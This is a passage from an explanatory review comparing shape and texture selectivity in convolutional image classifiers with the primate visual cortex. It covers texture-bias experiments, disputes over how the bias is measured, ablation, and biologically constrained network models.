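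The only network comparison in Lieber's abstract uses DISTS, a measure of image similarity based on a convolutional network and trained to predict how degraded an image looks to people. Lightly scrambled images were similar to fully scrambled ones according to DISTS, as they were in the V4 responses, but not according to standard similarity measures. A convolutional network can therefore reproduce this pattern, but the comparison doesn't show whether any of its units specialize in shape or texture.

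### Counting shape and texture dimensions in a classifier

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, estimated how much of a classifier's internal representation carries each kind of information. They repainted photographs in five texture styles and formed two kinds of pair. One photograph in two styles gives a pair with the same shape, and two photographs of different objects in one style give a pair with the same texture. For each dimension *i* of a layer, here one channel, they calculated the correlation across many pairs:

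ρ_i = Cov(z_i^a, z_i^b) / √(Var(z_i^a) · Var(z_i^b))

where z_i^a and z_i^b are the dimension's responses to the two images in a pair. A dimension that depends only on shape would have a correlation near 1 for same-shape pairs and near 0 for same-texture pairs. The researchers added up the correlations for shape and for texture, then converted the two sums and a baseline score into shares of the layer's 2,048 dimensions. The share belonging to the baseline covers everything else.

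| Network | Training images | Shape | Texture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50 | Photographs | 349 | 692 |
| ResNet50 | Repainted photographs only | 536 | 477 |
| ResNet152 | Photographs | 371 | 661 |
| BagNet, limited to 33-pixel patches | Photographs | 284 | 825 |
| BagNet, limited to 9-pixel patches | Photographs | 276 | 841 |

The method doesn't assign individual units to a shape group or a texture group, so the 349 for shape and 692 for texture in the first row are not counts of separate shape and texture units. The next table shows the correlations for two imaginary layers with four units each.

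| Unit | Specialized layer, shape | Specialized layer, texture | Mixed layer, shape | Mixed layer, texture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The sums are identical, so both layers would get the same number of shape and texture dimensions. The result measures how much each kind of information affects the layer as a whole but can't show whether separate units carry it.

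The BagNet results are another reason not to take the shape numbers literally. A network limited to 9-pixel patches can't follow an extended outline, yet it gets 276 shape dimensions, only 73 fewer than ResNet50. Two versions of one photograph share small edges and patches of light and dark as well as outlines, which could explain part of that count. The conversion into shares also assigns some dimensions to every category, even one whose correlations are all zero. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute numbers depend on their settings, and recommend comparing networks with each other. The clearest result from such comparisons is the change after training on repainted photographs.

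They also ranked the dimensions by how strongly each carried shape or texture, which comes closer to testing for specialization. They froze ResNet50 and trained a small network to mark objects using ResNet50's final features. Then they set the 300 dimensions ranked highest for either shape or texture to zero and measured how well the predicted regions overlapped the true ones.

| Dimensions removed | Separating objects from background | Labelling each pixel's object class |
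| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.6% | 50.9% |
| Top 300 for shape | 61.6% | 38.0% |
| Top 300 for texture | 66.3% | 37.6% |
| Top 300 for other information | 62.9% | 40.0% |

Removing shape dimensions impaired the separation of objects from background most, as specialization would predict, but removing dimensions for other information was nearly as harmful. Shape and texture dimensions mattered about equally for labelling pixels. In a different test, the researchers kept only the highest-ranked dimensions and retrained the additional network. The texture dimensions then worked better for ResNet50 trained on photographs, and the shape dimensions for the version trained on repainted photographs. The rankings therefore capture a real difference, but Islam and colleagues don't report how many dimensions rank highly for both shape and texture, so we can't tell whether the two groups are separate.

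### Why the brain and network results are hard to compare

Kim and colleagues found more V4 neurons whose responses varied mainly with shape than with texture, while Islam and colleagues found about twice as many texture dimensions as shape dimensions in ResNet50. The two studies measured different things, so we can't conclude from them that V4 favours shape and classifiers favour texture.

| | V4 recordings | ResNet50 estimate |
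| --- | --- | --- |
| What "shape" means | Simple outlines with a uniform fill | Whatever two repainted versions of a photograph share |
| What "texture" means | Patches of 21 chosen textures | Whatever different photographs repainted in one style share |
| Measure | Spread of each neuron's responses | Correlations added up across a layer |
| Result | A preference for each neuron | A share of the whole layer |

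In AlexNet, whether shape selectivity increases with depth depends on how shape is defined. Pospisil and colleagues found that units were more likely to follow object outlines from the third convolutional layer onwards. But by Islam and colleagues' measure, the shape share barely changes, from 20.7% in the second layer to 21.3% in the fifth. Comparing AlexNet with V4 would require the same images and the same score for both. Kim and colleagues' shapes and textures would be suitable, since their score, a ratio of spreads, can be calculated as easily for a network unit as for a neuron.

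## Do texture-selective units decide what the network sees?

A network can have texture-selective units without labeling images by texture, because the label depends on how later layers weight those units. Most of the evidence comes from altering images and checking whether the label changes, rather than from switching units off. When texture and shape conflict, ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet usually choose the class that matches the texture. Researchers still disagree about whether these classifiers need texture to recognize ordinary photographs, where the two agree.

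### Available, preferred or needed

Suppose a classifier has two classes and computes their scores from four units:

cat = 3 × fur + cat outline

elephant = 3 × elephant skin + elephant outline

Each unit gives 1 if its feature is in the image and 0 if it isn't.

| Image | Cat score | Elephant score | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary photograph of a cat | 4 | 0 | cat |
| Cat outline filled with elephant skin | 1 | 3 | elephant |
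| Cat with its fur smoothed away | 1 | 0 | cat |
| Cat with its outline broken up | 3 | 0 | cat |

In the second row, the shape and texture cues conflict. The cat outline unit responds correctly, so the shape information is available, but the label matches the texture. The network doesn't need texture, though, since it still labels the smoothed cat correctly. Much of the dispute over texture bias comes from confusing tests of which cue determines the label in a conflict with tests of whether texture is necessary.

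### Cats with elephant skin

The main source for the claim that classifiers are biased towards texture is *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). The researchers combined photographs of objects with images of textures using style transfer, an algorithm that keeps the layout of one image while matching the texture statistics of another. They used 16 categories, such as cat, elephant, clock and bottle, and made five images for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in total. When they calculated the bias, they left out the 80 images whose shape and texture categories matched.

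Ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. (The main text gives 300 milliseconds, but the timings in the appendix only add up with 200.) The researchers gave the same images to four networks. They had checked beforehand that all four could classify the original objects and textures correctly. The score was

shape bias = shape choices / (shape choices + texture choices)

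People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which were used in most of the single-unit studies, were the least texture-biased of the four networks.

The shape-bias score excludes every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture category, which makes the texture bias sound stronger than it is. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested networks on the same set of images. Their ResNet-50 chose the texture category for 48.4% of the images, the shape category for 11.7%, and something else for the other 40%. Its shape bias was therefore 11.7 / 60.1, or 19.5%, which implies a texture bias of about 80% even though it chose the texture category for less than half of the images.

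As a control, Geirhos and colleagues also told some people to ignore the texture, and they answered almost exactly as before. People told to ignore the shape still showed a substantial shape bias. In another control, the researchers filled object silhouettes with textures on a white background. People still favoured shape, but the networks' texture bias was less pronounced. The researchers consider these images harder to interpret because they separate shape from texture less cleanly.

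### What training does to the bias

The bias toward texture depends heavily on the training images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% after ordinary training.

They also tested BagNets, which classify images using only small patches. A BagNet limited to 9-pixel patches, trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet, included the right class in its five best guesses for 70.0% of images. When trained and tested on the repainted version, it did so for only 10.0%. Small patches are therefore enough to classify much of ImageNet, so training on it does little to make a network learn whole outlines.

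Hermann and colleagues tested whether shape is simply harder for these networks to learn, using Navon figures, which are large letters made of small copies of a different letter. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and training time for the large letter than for the small ones.

Hermann and colleagues then looked for the parts of ordinary training that favour texture. One is random cropping, which trains the network on random parts of each photograph, some covering as little as 8% of it. A crop that small may show an animal's fur but not its outline. Using the centre of each photograph instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Distorting colours and adding blur or noise also raised it, and the effects added up.

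| Training images for ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Shape category chosen | Texture category chosen | ImageNet accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| With colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| With colour distortion, blur and noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| The same, with crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
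| The same, with more frequent changes and longer training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The most shape-biased version lost 5.5 percentage points of accuracy. This may be because texture helps to separate ImageNet's classes, which include many dog breeds of similar shape. The loss could also come from the larger crops, which give the network less variety to learn from. However, across 16 networks with the same training settings, the more accurate ones tended to have a higher shape bias.

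Other changes mattered less. Replacing convolution with attention, which weights positions by their content, gave a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the matching convolutional network. SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching altered versions of the same photograph, gave 37.0%, but training on labels with the same alterations gave 40.4%, so SimCLR's advantage over standard training seems to come from the alterations. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the ventral stream, scored only 20.3% despite having the highest Brain-Score in its family. Similarly, de Paolis and colleagues found that a better Brain-Score didn't go with more human-like texture classes.

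### Shape information that the label doesn't reflect

A texture-biased network can still contain a lot of shape information. Hermann and colleagues froze the weights of AlexNet and ResNet-50 and trained a linear classifier, or decoder, on a layer's responses to identify either the shape category or the texture category of the conflicting images. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

| Network, trained on centre crops | Shape decoded from last convolutional layer | Texture decoded from last convolutional layer | Shape category chosen by the network itself |
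| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 77.9% | 65.6% | 19.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 66.2% | 80.9% | 16.3% |

In AlexNet, shape was easier to decode than texture, yet the network usually classified images by texture. Shape decoding accuracy fell through AlexNet's fully connected layers. In ResNet-50, it fell after the network averaged each channel over all positions, which discards information about where features are. Hermann and colleagues suggest that the classification layers remove shape information.

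The decoder had an advantage over the network's own final layers. It was trained on images in which shape and texture conflicted, so it could learn which features still indicated shape, whereas the final layers were trained only on photographs in which the two agreed. The comparison therefore shows that a different readout could use the shape information, but not how hard it would be to learn such a readout from photographs.

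Drawings provide similar evidence, since they have little surface texture. *The representation of object drawings and sketches* (2020) reports that the features early and intermediate layers learn from photographs are enough to recognize drawings once researchers retrain part of the network on drawings. The limitation again seems to come partly from how the network uses its features.

### Removing one cue at a time

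Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the conflict experiment can't show what a network relies on. A network may follow texture because it is the more conspicuous cue in those images, and still depend mainly on shape in ordinary photographs. The experiment also leaves out colour. They raise three further objections to its design:

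- **Mixed cues.** Style transfer copies colours and pieces of contour along with the texture, so the network may be following these instead.
- **Texture in the background.** The texture covers the whole image, while the shape occupies only part of it. A network that adds up local evidence will therefore find more evidence for the texture class.
- **Icons.** People answered by clicking on small silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to match shapes.

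The earlier silhouette control gives some support to the objection about the background, because the networks' bias was weaker when the texture stayed inside the object. The objection about the icons is harder to assess. The icons were there when people tried to follow texture, so they could have contributed to the shape bias in that control too. But they seem unlikely to explain most of a 95.9% bias.

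Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from 800 ordinary photographs, 50 in each of 16 categories. Twenty people saw one version of each photograph for 200 milliseconds and chose from written category names. The researchers changed the photographs in four ways:

- To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar value. This smooths faint grain but keeps strong edges.
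- To disrupt global shape, they cut the photograph into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6×6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide.
- To remove colour, they converted the photograph to greyscale.

They then divided accuracy on the altered photographs by accuracy on the originals. The table shows this retained accuracy for people and some of the networks.

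| | Texture smoothed | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Greyscale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, standard training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, newer training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 92.5% | 94.9% | 64.7% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 89.2% | 87.0% | 24.0% | 98.7% |
| CLIP ViT | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% | 98.4% |

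The standard ResNet50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when texture was smoothed, but only 28% after the 6×6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape. With newer training, the same architecture kept 62% after the shuffle, and ConvNeXtV2, a more recent convolutional network, kept 65%. CLIP, which learned by matching images with captions, came closest to people. But newer training methods aren't always enough. EfficientNet, a convolutional network trained with more elaborate methods than the standard ResNet50, did worse than it after the 6×6 shuffle.

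They also removed two cues at once. Networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and almost failed with only colour. However, networks depended more on texture in satellite images than in ordinary photographs, which supports Hermann and colleagues' view that the data largely determine which cues a network uses.

### Does the reply hold up?

The comparison between 80% and 28% is less fair than it looks, because the researchers removed much more shape than texture. They measured that a filter almost identical to the one in the experiment left about 52% of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. Stronger smoothing would probably have reduced the networks' performance more, but it would also have damaged more of the outlines. The measurements are also rough, because they estimate texture from local variation and fine detail. Sharp outlines contribute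 to both, so some of the remaining "texture" may be outline.

The choice of photographs also made texture seem less necessary. Most of the 800 were photographs that a ResNet50 had classified very confidently, in broad categories such as car and dog. When Burgert and colleagues tested a ResNet50 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, it retained an average of 62% of its accuracy with texture smoothed, compared with 80% on the 800 photographs, and 24% after the 6×6 shuffle. The shuffle still reduced accuracy more than smoothing did in 88% of classes, but losing nearly two-fifths of accuracy to smoothing indicates more than a small dependence on texture.

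Shuffling also creates false edges wherever two pieces meet. To measure their effect, the researchers drew these thin boundary lines onto the original image without moving any pieces.

| Network and grid | Lines only | Pieces shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50, standard training, 4×4 | 80.9% | 54.8% |
| ResNet50, standard training, 8×8 | 54.0% | 6.9% |
| ResNet50, newer training, 4×4 | 87.0% | 83.7% |
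| ResNet50, newer training, 8×8 | 55.4% | 34.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2, 8×8 | 91.1% | 34.7% |

As Burgert and colleagues say, the lines explain only part of the effect, and they explain little of it for ConvNeXtV2. For the standard ResNet50, the lines alone cause about half as much damage as shuffling on the 8×8 grid, and for the version with newer training, they cause most of the damage on both grids. The lines are only two pixels wide, so they don't reproduce the abrupt change where a sharply focused piece sits beside a blurred one. High-low frequency detectors respond to that kind of change, so the control may underestimate how many false boundaries the network detects.

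Smoothing an image could weaken boundary signals as well as texture, because it removes the fine detail that high-low frequency detectors need on one side of a boundary. Geirhos and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained only on repainted images was far more shape-biased than the ordinary one but coped worse with blur. On a standard test of defocus blur, its error score was 88.8, compared with 74.7 for the ordinary network. They suggest that it had learned to rely on sharp edges. Smoothing is therefore not a pure test of texture, since the more shape-biased network should otherwise have tolerated blur better.

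The scoring was stricter for networks than for people. Burgert and colleagues counted a network's answer as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 0.5, whereas a person only had to click on the best guess. When they scored each network by its top choice instead, the standard ResNet50 kept 36% of its accuracy after the 6×6 shuffle, and ConvNeXtV2 kept 75%, almost the same as people. The gap between people and the standard network is real, but the scoring rule seems to explain part of the gap for ConvNeXtV2.

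Even at face value, the results don't contradict all of the original claim. Geirhos and colleagues argued that texture matters more than global shape, and the standard ResNet50 lost slightly more of its accuracy from smoothing (20.5%) than from the 3×3 shuffle (16.8%). People lost only 2.1% from smoothing, but they also lost only 3.5% from the shuffle, even though they strongly preferred shape in the conflict experiment. A single piece in the 3×3 shuffle can contain a whole dog's head, so the shuffle is a weak test of whether people or networks need global shape.

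### Which part of the dispute is about words?

The two groups define texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues use the statistical definition given earlier, under which the elements of a texture can be small shapes, so a photograph of many bottles side by side counts as a texture. Burgert and colleagues limit texture to repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and count the contours of an object's parts as shape. A network that recognizes a bottle from a fragment of its neck, wherever that fragment appears, is using local shape by Burgert and colleagues' definition, but the same behaviour could count as following texture in the conflict experiment.

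| Question | Kind of question | Answer so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do standard ImageNet classifiers follow texture in conflicting images? | Fact | Usually, though the strength depends on training |
| Does convolution make the bias unavoidable? | Fact | No, and all three groups agree on this |
| Do standard classifiers need fine surface texture? | Fact | Partly, and more for all of ImageNet than for 16 broad categories |
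| Do they need local contours more than texture? | Fact | Probably, but the two manipulations were unequal |
| Do repeated bottles or scattered bottle necks count as texture? | Definition | It depends on the group |
| Does "bias" mean preference or need? | Definition | Each experiment measures one of them |

The word "inherently" exaggerates the disagreement. Burgert and colleagues deny that convolutional networks are inherently texture-biased, but Geirhos and colleagues had already concluded that the bias came from ImageNet and not from the network's design. A better summary is that standard classifiers rely heavily on local information, both texture and small pieces of contour, and follow the texture category too readily when texture and shape conflict.

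### Texture-like responses in human cortex

In *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022) found evidence that the human visual cortex doesn't represent objects mainly by their shape, even though people strongly prefer shape. They studied category-selective regions, which respond more to some kinds of object than to others and which many researchers believe underlie object perception. Responses in these regions didn't reliably distinguish photographs of objects from synthetic images with similar features in scrambled arrangements, although people are very sensitive to that difference.

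To answer as they do, people must therefore use some source of information about arrangement that these measurements didn't reveal. That information may come from other brain areas, or it may exist in the same regions in a pattern too fine for brain imaging, which averages the activity of many neurons. Jagadeesh's dissertation, *Texture and object representation for human visual perception* (2022), proposes that visual cortex supplies a large set of complex features, which the brain selects and combines depending on attention and the task. On this view, shape-based behaviour depends on the readout, which is how later processing weights the features. But a readout can't recover information that is completely absent, so the brain must have more than texture-like features to use.

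Other recordings suggest that the balance between texture and object selectivity varies across the visual stream. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* reports a texture bias in macaque IT, using objects whose shape, texture and pose varied independently. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* used two image generators to search for images that drive neurons strongly, one tending to produce texture-like images and the other object-like ones. The object-like generator did progressively better relative to the other at later stages of the ventral stream. The generators also differ in architecture and training, so this shift may not be entirely due to the difference between textures and objects. In the V4 recordings described earlier, neural responses also differed more between paired photographs than between paired scrambled images, which is another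 reason not to treat the cortex as selective only for texture.

*Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) makes a similar argument about networks, attributing their match with human visual processing to texture-like features. If that is correct, a classifier could predict responses in the cortex well and still label a cat with elephant skin differently from people. The units and neurons would share texture-like features, but the network's final layers would use them differently from whatever produces a person's answer. Hermann and colleagues' decoding results make this plausible for the network, since shape information was available before the final layers but had less influence on the label.

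### Silencing the units

These experiments don't show which units determine the label, because smoothing or shuffling an image changes the responses of texture, edge and boundary units at once. Ablation is a more direct test, in which a researcher sets chosen units to zero and leaves the image unchanged.

Ablation can reveal large and specific effects. In later work on a network that recognizes places, Bau and colleagues silenced the few late units that mattered most for one class, which badly damaged recognition of that class but had little effect on the others. However, they chose those units for their importance to the class, not for their selectivity for texture. Islam and colleagues did choose dimensions by how strongly they carried shape or texture, but they measured the effect of ablating them on marking objects in an image, not on the classifier's labels.

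A test of texture bias would silence texture units, then measure accuracy on ordinary photographs and shape bias on images whose shape and texture conflict. It would also silence an equal number of other units with similar average responses, because removing almost any large group of units may impair the network. In the toy classifier, silencing the elephant skin unit changes the label of the cat with elephant skin from "elephant" to "cat". Silencing the fur unit leaves the label of an ordinary cat photograph unchanged, because the outline unit is enough. Testing only on ordinary photographs could therefore make a unit seem unimportant even though it decides the label when shape and texture conflict.

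The layer of the silenced units also matters. InceptionV1's early texture units indirectly feed its object boundary detectors, so silencing the texture units could damage the network's information about shape. A fall in accuracy therefore wouldn't prove that the label depended on texture. A fairer test would block only the routes from the texture units to the label that bypass the boundary detectors.

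## Which differences between networks and brains could explain the mismatches?

AlexNet's second layer responds more strongly to naturalistic texture than to noise, as V2 does. But ordinary classifiers identify objects by texture where people use shape, and nobody has shown that classifier units signal which side of an edge the object is on. Classifiers differ from visual systems in their wiring, their training and the images they receive, and any of these differences could explain the mismatches. The best evidence comes from experiments that build one biological constraint into a network and then measure its units again, although most of these experiments measured something other than texture or boundary selectivity.

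### From a shared feature to a shared cause

A shared pressure is a natural explanation for a feature that both a network and a brain develop, but a feature found only in the brain may come from a constraint that the network doesn't face.

It is risky to infer a shared cause from a feature that networks and brains have in common, or to infer a specific cause from a feature that networks lack. V2's texture preference also appears in models that learn without labels, so learning to name objects can't be the pressure common to all these systems. A missing feature is even harder to interpret, because brains and networks differ in many ways at once, and any of those differences could be responsible.

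Several constraints can produce the same feature of the visual system, and a constraint that produces it in one model may fail in another. For example, many cells that send signals from the eye to the brain have centre-surround receptive fields, which means that light in the centre and light around it have opposite effects. One earlier model produced such fields by adding noise to images and penalising firing, and another by limiting the number of connections. Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, produced them by limiting the number of neurons. When they instead tried noise and a penalty on activity in their network, the receptive fields stayed oriented, like those in V1.

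The table separates differences that researchers have changed in a network from those that they have only proposed or compared indirectly.

| Difference | Possible effect on texture or boundary units | Changed in an experiment? | What the experiment measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow optic nerve | Stronger signals at edges than in uniform areas | Yes | Early receptive fields |
| Wiring length and layout | Units with similar preferences cluster | Indirectly | Maps of orientation and object category |
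| Fixed, noisy V1 stage | Less reliance on faint texture | Yes | Robustness to altered images |
| Competition between neurons | Fewer responses to partial matches | Yes | Orientation tuning and, in one model, texture preference |
| Feedback | Signals about which side owns an edge | Only by comparing different networks | Surround suppression and border ownership |
| Moving scenes | Signals about which side owns an edge | Yes | Border ownership |
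| Learning without labels | Less reliance on texture | Yes | Texture bias and cortical maps |
| Two eyes and a moving gaze | Boundaries learned from depth | Not in these studies | – |

### The optic nerve and what comes after it

The optic nerve has far fewer fibres than the visual cortex has neurons. Lindsey and colleagues imposed a similar bottleneck on small networks trained to classify greyscale images of ten kinds of object. Two convolutional layers represented the retina, and up to four more, with 32 channels each, represented the ventral stream. The researchers varied the number of channels at the retina's output.

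With 32 channels there was no bottleneck, and most units at the retina's output had oriented receptive fields. With four channels or fewer, these units had centre-surround fields, and most of the oriented fields appeared one layer later, in the model's V1. This happened in every version with at least one convolutional layer after the retina.

Suppose a row of pixels has the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and a centre-surround unit doubles the pixel at its centre and subtracts the two neighbours. At the four inner positions, the results are 0, −1, 1 and 0, so the output is nonzero only at the edge. A unit in the next layer can detect the edge by subtracting the −1 on the dark side from the 1 on the bright side, which gives 2. Lindsey and colleagues found much the same arrangement in their trained networks, where oriented units received input mainly from centre-surround units lined up with the edge.

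The narrow optic nerve didn't force the network to discard fine texture, or anything else in the image, because even the tightest bottleneck passed on one number per pixel of a greyscale image. When a deep network followed the retina, the retina's output was close to a linear copy of the image (a linear model explained about 90% of the variation). Lindsey and colleagues didn't test texture or boundary units, and they describe the receptive fields in later layers only as complex shapes that were neither clearly oriented nor circular. So there is good evidence that a bottleneck can explain the difference between the retina and V1, but little reason so far to think it explains the mismatches in V2 or V4.

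The number of later layers also affects early units. In *Computational evidence for an inverse relationship between retinal and brain complexity*, Slapik (2025) trained two- to five-layer versions of LeNet-5, an early convolutional network. First-layer units in the two-layer networks responded strongly to a smaller share of images than those in deeper networks. They also preferred one class of object more strongly, though the difference from the three-layer networks could have been due to chance.

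Slapik also measured how many independent ways the first layer's responses varied, using the participation ratio:

PR = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

where each λ_i is the variance along one independent direction. If two units vary equally and independently, both variances are 1 and PR is 4 / 2 = 2. If the units always rise and fall together, the variances are 2 and 0, and PR is 4 / 4 = 1. The ratio was lower in the deeper networks, whose first layers also made the object class harder for a linear decoder to read.

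The influence of later layers on earlier ones complicates any comparison between a network layer and a visual area. AlexNet has six layers after its second, and V2 has V4, IT and other areas after it. If AlexNet's second layer differs from V2, the reason could be the processing that follows it rather than the layer itself. However, Slapik's networks had only six first-layer filters each, so the effect may be smaller in AlexNet.

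### Wiring length and cortical layout

Connections in the brain take up space and use energy. Neurons that often fire together need less wiring if they are close together, which may be why neurons with similar preferences tend to cluster. If so, a network that has to limit its wiring should develop clusters of texture units and shape units, and neighbouring units should have overlapping preferences.

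Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization*, tested this idea by placing the units of each convolutional layer in ResNet-18 on a flat simulated sheet of cortex. They trained the network to minimize

L = L_task + α Σ_k SL_k

where L_task is the error on the learning task. SL_k is low when nearby units in layer *k* respond more alike than distant ones, and α sets how much this matters. The task was SimCLR, which needs no labels. The table shows the effect of the spatial constraint at α = 0.25.

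| Measure | No spatial constraint | Spatial constraint | Brain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smoothness of the orientation map | 0.28–0.39 | 0.64–0.83 | 0.68 (macaque V1) |
| Units sharply tuned to orientation | 35–50% | 20–31% | 45% (macaque V1) |
| Effective dimensionality of a late layer | 27.8 | 13.2 | 16.7 (human ventral temporal cortex) |
| Accuracy at naming objects from the network's features | 48.5% | 43.9% | – |

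(Effective dimensionality, like Slapik's ratio, measures how many independent ways the responses vary.)

The constraint made the map and the dimensionality more like the brain's, but made orientation tuning less like V1's. Margalit and colleagues chose the value of α that gave the best overall match to brain data, so the agreement is partly a result of fitting.

The constraint's benefit also depended on how they compared the network with the brain. It made no difference when they predicted brain responses from weighted sums of many units, but it improved the match considerably when they matched single units to single points in human brain scans. Comparing single units with single neurons, as Pospisil and colleagues did for V4, would therefore make a similar effect on texture or boundary selectivity easier to find.

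Margalit and colleagues trained the network for smoothness rather than minimizing wiring length directly. They then estimated how much wiring the network would need to connect active units in neighbouring layers, and found that the length fell as α rose. Direct minimization is difficult in a convolutional network because units in the same channel share weights, so changing the weights of one unit also changes those of distant units.

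Their main tests covered V1 and the high-level areas that respond to categories such as faces. They give only initial results for the areas in between, because fewer recordings are available for comparison. A useful next step would be to show the network the shapes and textures that Kim and colleagues used in V4. Since V4 has sparse clusters for shape and texture but no columns, a very smooth map in the network would be evidence against the model.

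Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut's *A connectivity-constrained computational account of topographic organization in primate high-level visual cortex* describes a model that also formed clusters for different kinds of object. The model limited the length of connections and controlled whether they excite or inhibit. In Margalit and colleagues' comparison, it had more than twice as many category-selective patches as human cortex. Results from both models suggest that spatial constraints affect where units with similar preferences end up, but do not establish that these constraints affect how much a unit prefers texture to shape.

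### A fixed, noisy V1 stage

An ordinary classifier learns its first filters during training, and once trained, they always give the same response to the same image. Dapello and colleagues instead put a fixed simulation of V1, with noisy responses, at the front of convolutional networks. They found that this made the networks more robust to image perturbations (*Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness to Image Perturbations*, 2020).

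Noise makes small differences between images less reliable, so a network with a noisy first stage might learn to rely less on faint, fine texture and more on strong edges. But better robustness doesn't show that this happened, because a network could resist small changes to an image and still label a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. Conversely, the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on repainted images had a strong shape bias but poorer tolerance of blur.

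A V1-like first stage is also not enough to produce V2's texture preference. When Laskar and colleagues gave AlexNet's second layer random weights but kept the trained first layer, the second layer lost most of that preference. The second stage also has to combine the first stage's outputs in a suitable way. *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023) also builds biological constraints into a network, but it models V1, where neurons barely show the texture preference.

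### Competition between neurons

In AlexNet and similar classifiers, most units in a layer respond without affecting each other. In the cortex, neurons inhibit their neighbours. Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, studied a model in which neurons with similar preferences inhibit each other most. Each neuron *k* has an internal state u_k, which changes over time according to

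du_k/dt = (1/τ) · (b_k − Σ G_kn · a_n − u_k)

a_k = max(0, u_k − λ)

Here b_k is the input that matches the neuron's weights, a_n is the response of another neuron *n*, and G_kn is the overlap between the two neurons' weights. The constant τ sets the speed of the changes, λ is a threshold, and the sum runs over all the other neurons.

Suppose an image has two features, an edge and a repeating pattern. A boundary unit has a weight of 1 for the edge and 0 for the repetition, and a stripe unit has a weight of 0.6 for the edge and 0.8 for the repetition. The overlap between their weights is 0.6, and λ is 0.1. The table shows the responses after they settle.

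| Image | Boundary unit, no competition | Boundary unit, with competition | Stripe unit, no competition | Stripe unit, with competition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One edge | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Striped awning | 0.9 | 0.19 | 1.3 | 1.19 |

A boundary unit responds just as strongly to a striped awning as to a single edge unless other units compete with it. If they do, a stripe unit suppresses the boundary unit because it matches the awning better. Competition could therefore reduce a boundary unit's responses to edges within a surface. InceptionV1's unit 345 may lack the weights to prevent these responses.

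Paiton and colleagues found this kind of sharpening in networks trained on natural images. An ordinary rectified unit's response doesn't change when you add a pattern that doesn't overlap with the unit's weights, but in the competing network, adding such a pattern usually reduced the response. The competing neurons were also more sharply tuned to orientation and harder to fool with small, deliberately chosen changes to the image. However, the networks had only one layer, and the tests used striped gratings and natural images, not object boundaries.

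Bowren and colleagues measured texture preference while changing a similar penalty in a model of V2. A stronger penalty raised the average modulation index, with the reservations described earlier, but their other tests showed drawbacks. The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the model's responses at the weaker and stronger of their two main penalty settings, and on the responses of a related model that doesn't control sparsity directly.

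| Task | Penalty of 0.5 | Penalty of 4.0 | Related model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognize one of 15 textures | 72.3% | 46.4% | 78.3% |
| Choose one of six angles between two lines | 81.8% | 47.8% | 90.8% |
| Tell which side of a contour is the object | 62.3% | 59.9% | 63.5% |

A higher penalty made the model prefer texture more strongly but made its responses less useful for telling textures apart. This is good evidence that a V2-like modulation index doesn't prove V2-like texture processing. However, sparse coding was much better than the related model at filling in deleted parts of an image. That might help a visual system deal with partly hidden objects, an ability that classification scores don't measure well.

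### Context without feedback

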